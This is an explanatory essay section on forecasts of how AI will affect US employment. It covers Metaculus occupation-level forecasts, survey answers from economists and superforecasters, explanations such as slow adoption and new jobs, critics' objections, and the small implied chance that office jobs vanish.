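### Forecasts for particular occupations

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has more recent forecasts, including five by professional forecasters who explain their reasoning in writing. In early December 2026, its headline forecast was that US employment would be 1% higher in 2027 than in 2025, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. Metaculus' detailed statistics for 5 December give slightly different medians of 0%, −0.9% and −2.2%, possibly because the two pages update at different times. The difference is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty about 2035, for which the middle half of the combined forecast runs from −11% to +5%.

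The detailed statistics also cover particular occupations.

| Occupation | Change by 2030 | Change by 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −32% to +5% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −27% to +4% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27% to +3% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19% to +8% |
| School teachers | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13% to +4% |
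| Engineers | +3.7% | +4.9% | −8% to +23% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1% to +29% |

Forecasters expect developers, lawyers, financial specialists and sales representatives to lose jobs because AI can do many of their tasks. Teachers are also highly exposed to AI, but forecasters think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Forecasters expect some physical jobs to be affected too, with robots starting to replace warehouse workers by 2035. Their median forecast for labourers and movers is a 6.5% fall in employment, which is larger than the fall for lawyers.

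One professional forecaster expects few job losses by 2030, because many jobs will still need a person for part of the work, cheaper services will attract more customers, and new jobs will appear. This forecaster expects AI to have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh these three effects. Another thinks that even jobs that look easy to automate include many uncommon, awkward tasks that AI will take time to learn.

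Metaculus also asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. The median forecast for 2035 is then a 0.7% rise instead of a 2.2% fall. The difference, about 2.9% of employment or nearly 5 million jobs, is only a rough estimate of how much forecasters expect further AI progress to reduce employment, since different people answered the two questions.

### Do these forecasts contradict the dates for AI?

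The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In April, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of August 2032 for AGI, yet they expect about nine in ten software developer jobs to still exist in 2035. In October 2025, Cunningham noticed that Metaculus forecasts similarly combined rapid AI progress with nearly flat economic trends. He suggests that averaging might hide dramatic effects if forecasters are unsure or disagree about when AI will improve.

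**Weaker AI.** In the economists' rapid scenario, AI beats people at most tasks but not necessarily all, as HLMI would, so people could keep many jobs by doing the remaining tasks. But AI in that scenario also surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, which is close to full automation of those occupations. The forecasts also run to 2050, so a weaker AI in 2030 explains them only if AI hardly improves over the following twenty years.

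**Slow adoption** is a good explanation for the 2030 forecasts. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the participation forecasts are for the start of that year, so employers would have had no time to react to the AI described. Economists also pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found another cause of delay, which is that companies have historically waited for recessions to make layoffs due to automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Employment could then look stable for years before falling suddenly.

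Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the 2035 forecasts. A Metaculus forecaster cites photographic processing workers, whose numbers halved between 2010 and 2015 after digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. If AI could do all office work by the start of 2028 and office jobs then declined at that rate, about 62% of them would be gone by 2035. That would be 23% of all US jobs, if office jobs are the 37% that Dingel and Neiman estimate can be done from home. Even if the decline started in August 2032, about a third of office jobs would be gone by mid-2035. For the number of developers to fall by only 10%, adoption would have to be much slower than it was in photography, or AI would have to arrive later.

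People who lose office work might find jobs elsewhere, and the economists seem to expect this, since they forecast growth in care and service work. This could explain why total employment falls so little in the forecasts, but not why white-collar work keeps its share of the labour force or why Metaculus forecasters expect so few losses among lawyers, unless the new jobs are in the same occupations.

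Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model displaced workers who have to search for jobs in other occupations. Even in their extreme scenario, AI performs slightly less than half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy grows by 15% a year in that scenario, whereas the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.3% a year up to 2030 in that survey's rapid scenario.

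Some answers are hard to explain unless participants failed to take the scenario seriously. Superforecasters expected generative AI to assist with only 33% of work hours in 2050 in the rapid scenario, less than the share of today's jobs that people can do from home. Economists said 62%, which is more plausible given how much care work they expected. Yet they also expected the white-collar share of employment to stay flat for two decades after AI had overtaken paralegals and clerical workers. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on historical data, which their survey displayed prominently.

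Slow adoption and new jobs can together explain most of the forecasts of total employment up to 2030. The last explanation seems the most important for office jobs in 2050. The alternative is that economists expect customers and laws to protect far more office work than the 10–20% estimated earlier.

### The critics and their reply

In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, argues that many of the forecasts will prove too cautious "by a factor of 10 or so". He gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s, whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. He forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 2.5% in the late 2040s.

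He suspects that many participants assumed AI would stop improving just after 2030, which let them avoid making strange predictions. He also thinks they applied ordinary rates of adoption to a technology that could speed up its own adoption. An established firm might take a decade to reorganise around AI, but a new firm staffed mostly by AI wouldn't need to reorganise or recruit. This is a serious objection to comparing AI's adoption with electricity's, though a new firm would still need customers and, in many professions, a licence.

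He thinks the answers from AI company staff were moderate because the people who expected the largest effects were too busy to take part. This is possible, since only 30 of the roughly 2,200 people the organisers listed completed the survey. But his own forecasts were the most extreme of any superforecaster in the group, so he is hardly a neutral judge of which answers look odd.

Economists mostly reply with an argument about demand. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects serious disruption within many occupations, sometimes very quickly, but not lasting mass unemployment. He questions predictions that combine explosive growth with mass unemployment, because somebody has to want the extra output, and spending on new things has always created new work.

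Berger's question shows that an employment forecast needs to consider who will buy products as well as what machines can do. But demand for new products doesn't necessarily create jobs for people. If AI can make those products too, the owners of AI and robots could keep buying more while fewer people worked.

The economists can also point to AI's small effects on employment so far. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact" of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). This is weak evidence about employment in 2035, because AI cannot yet do every office job.

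### What chance do they give to office jobs vanishing?

None of these groups' median forecasts has non-physical jobs disappearing entirely, and the forecasts imply only a small chance of it. If all the non-physical jobs, about 37% of the total, disappeared and everyone who had held them stopped looking for work, labor force participation would fall from 62.6% to about 39%. The economists' combined forecast for the rapid scenario gives about a 14% chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050, so the chance of 39% or less must be smaller. The rapid scenario itself has a 14% chance of happening, so the overall chance is at most about 2%, plus a little from the slower scenarios.

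This calculation applies only if former office workers leave the labour force. If they became carers or electricians, office work could vanish while participation stayed high. Economists gave no range for the white-collar share, so their answers don't show how likely they thought this outcome was.

Metaculus' occupation forecasts avoid this problem because they count people in each job. The forecast for software developers gives a 25% chance that their number will fall by more than 32% by 2035. A bell curve fitted to the lower half of that forecast would put the chance of a 90% fall at under 1%. The forecast's actual figure is probably higher, since the predictions of forecasters who expect AI to replace developers altogether wouldn't fit a bell curve, but the chance would still be remote.
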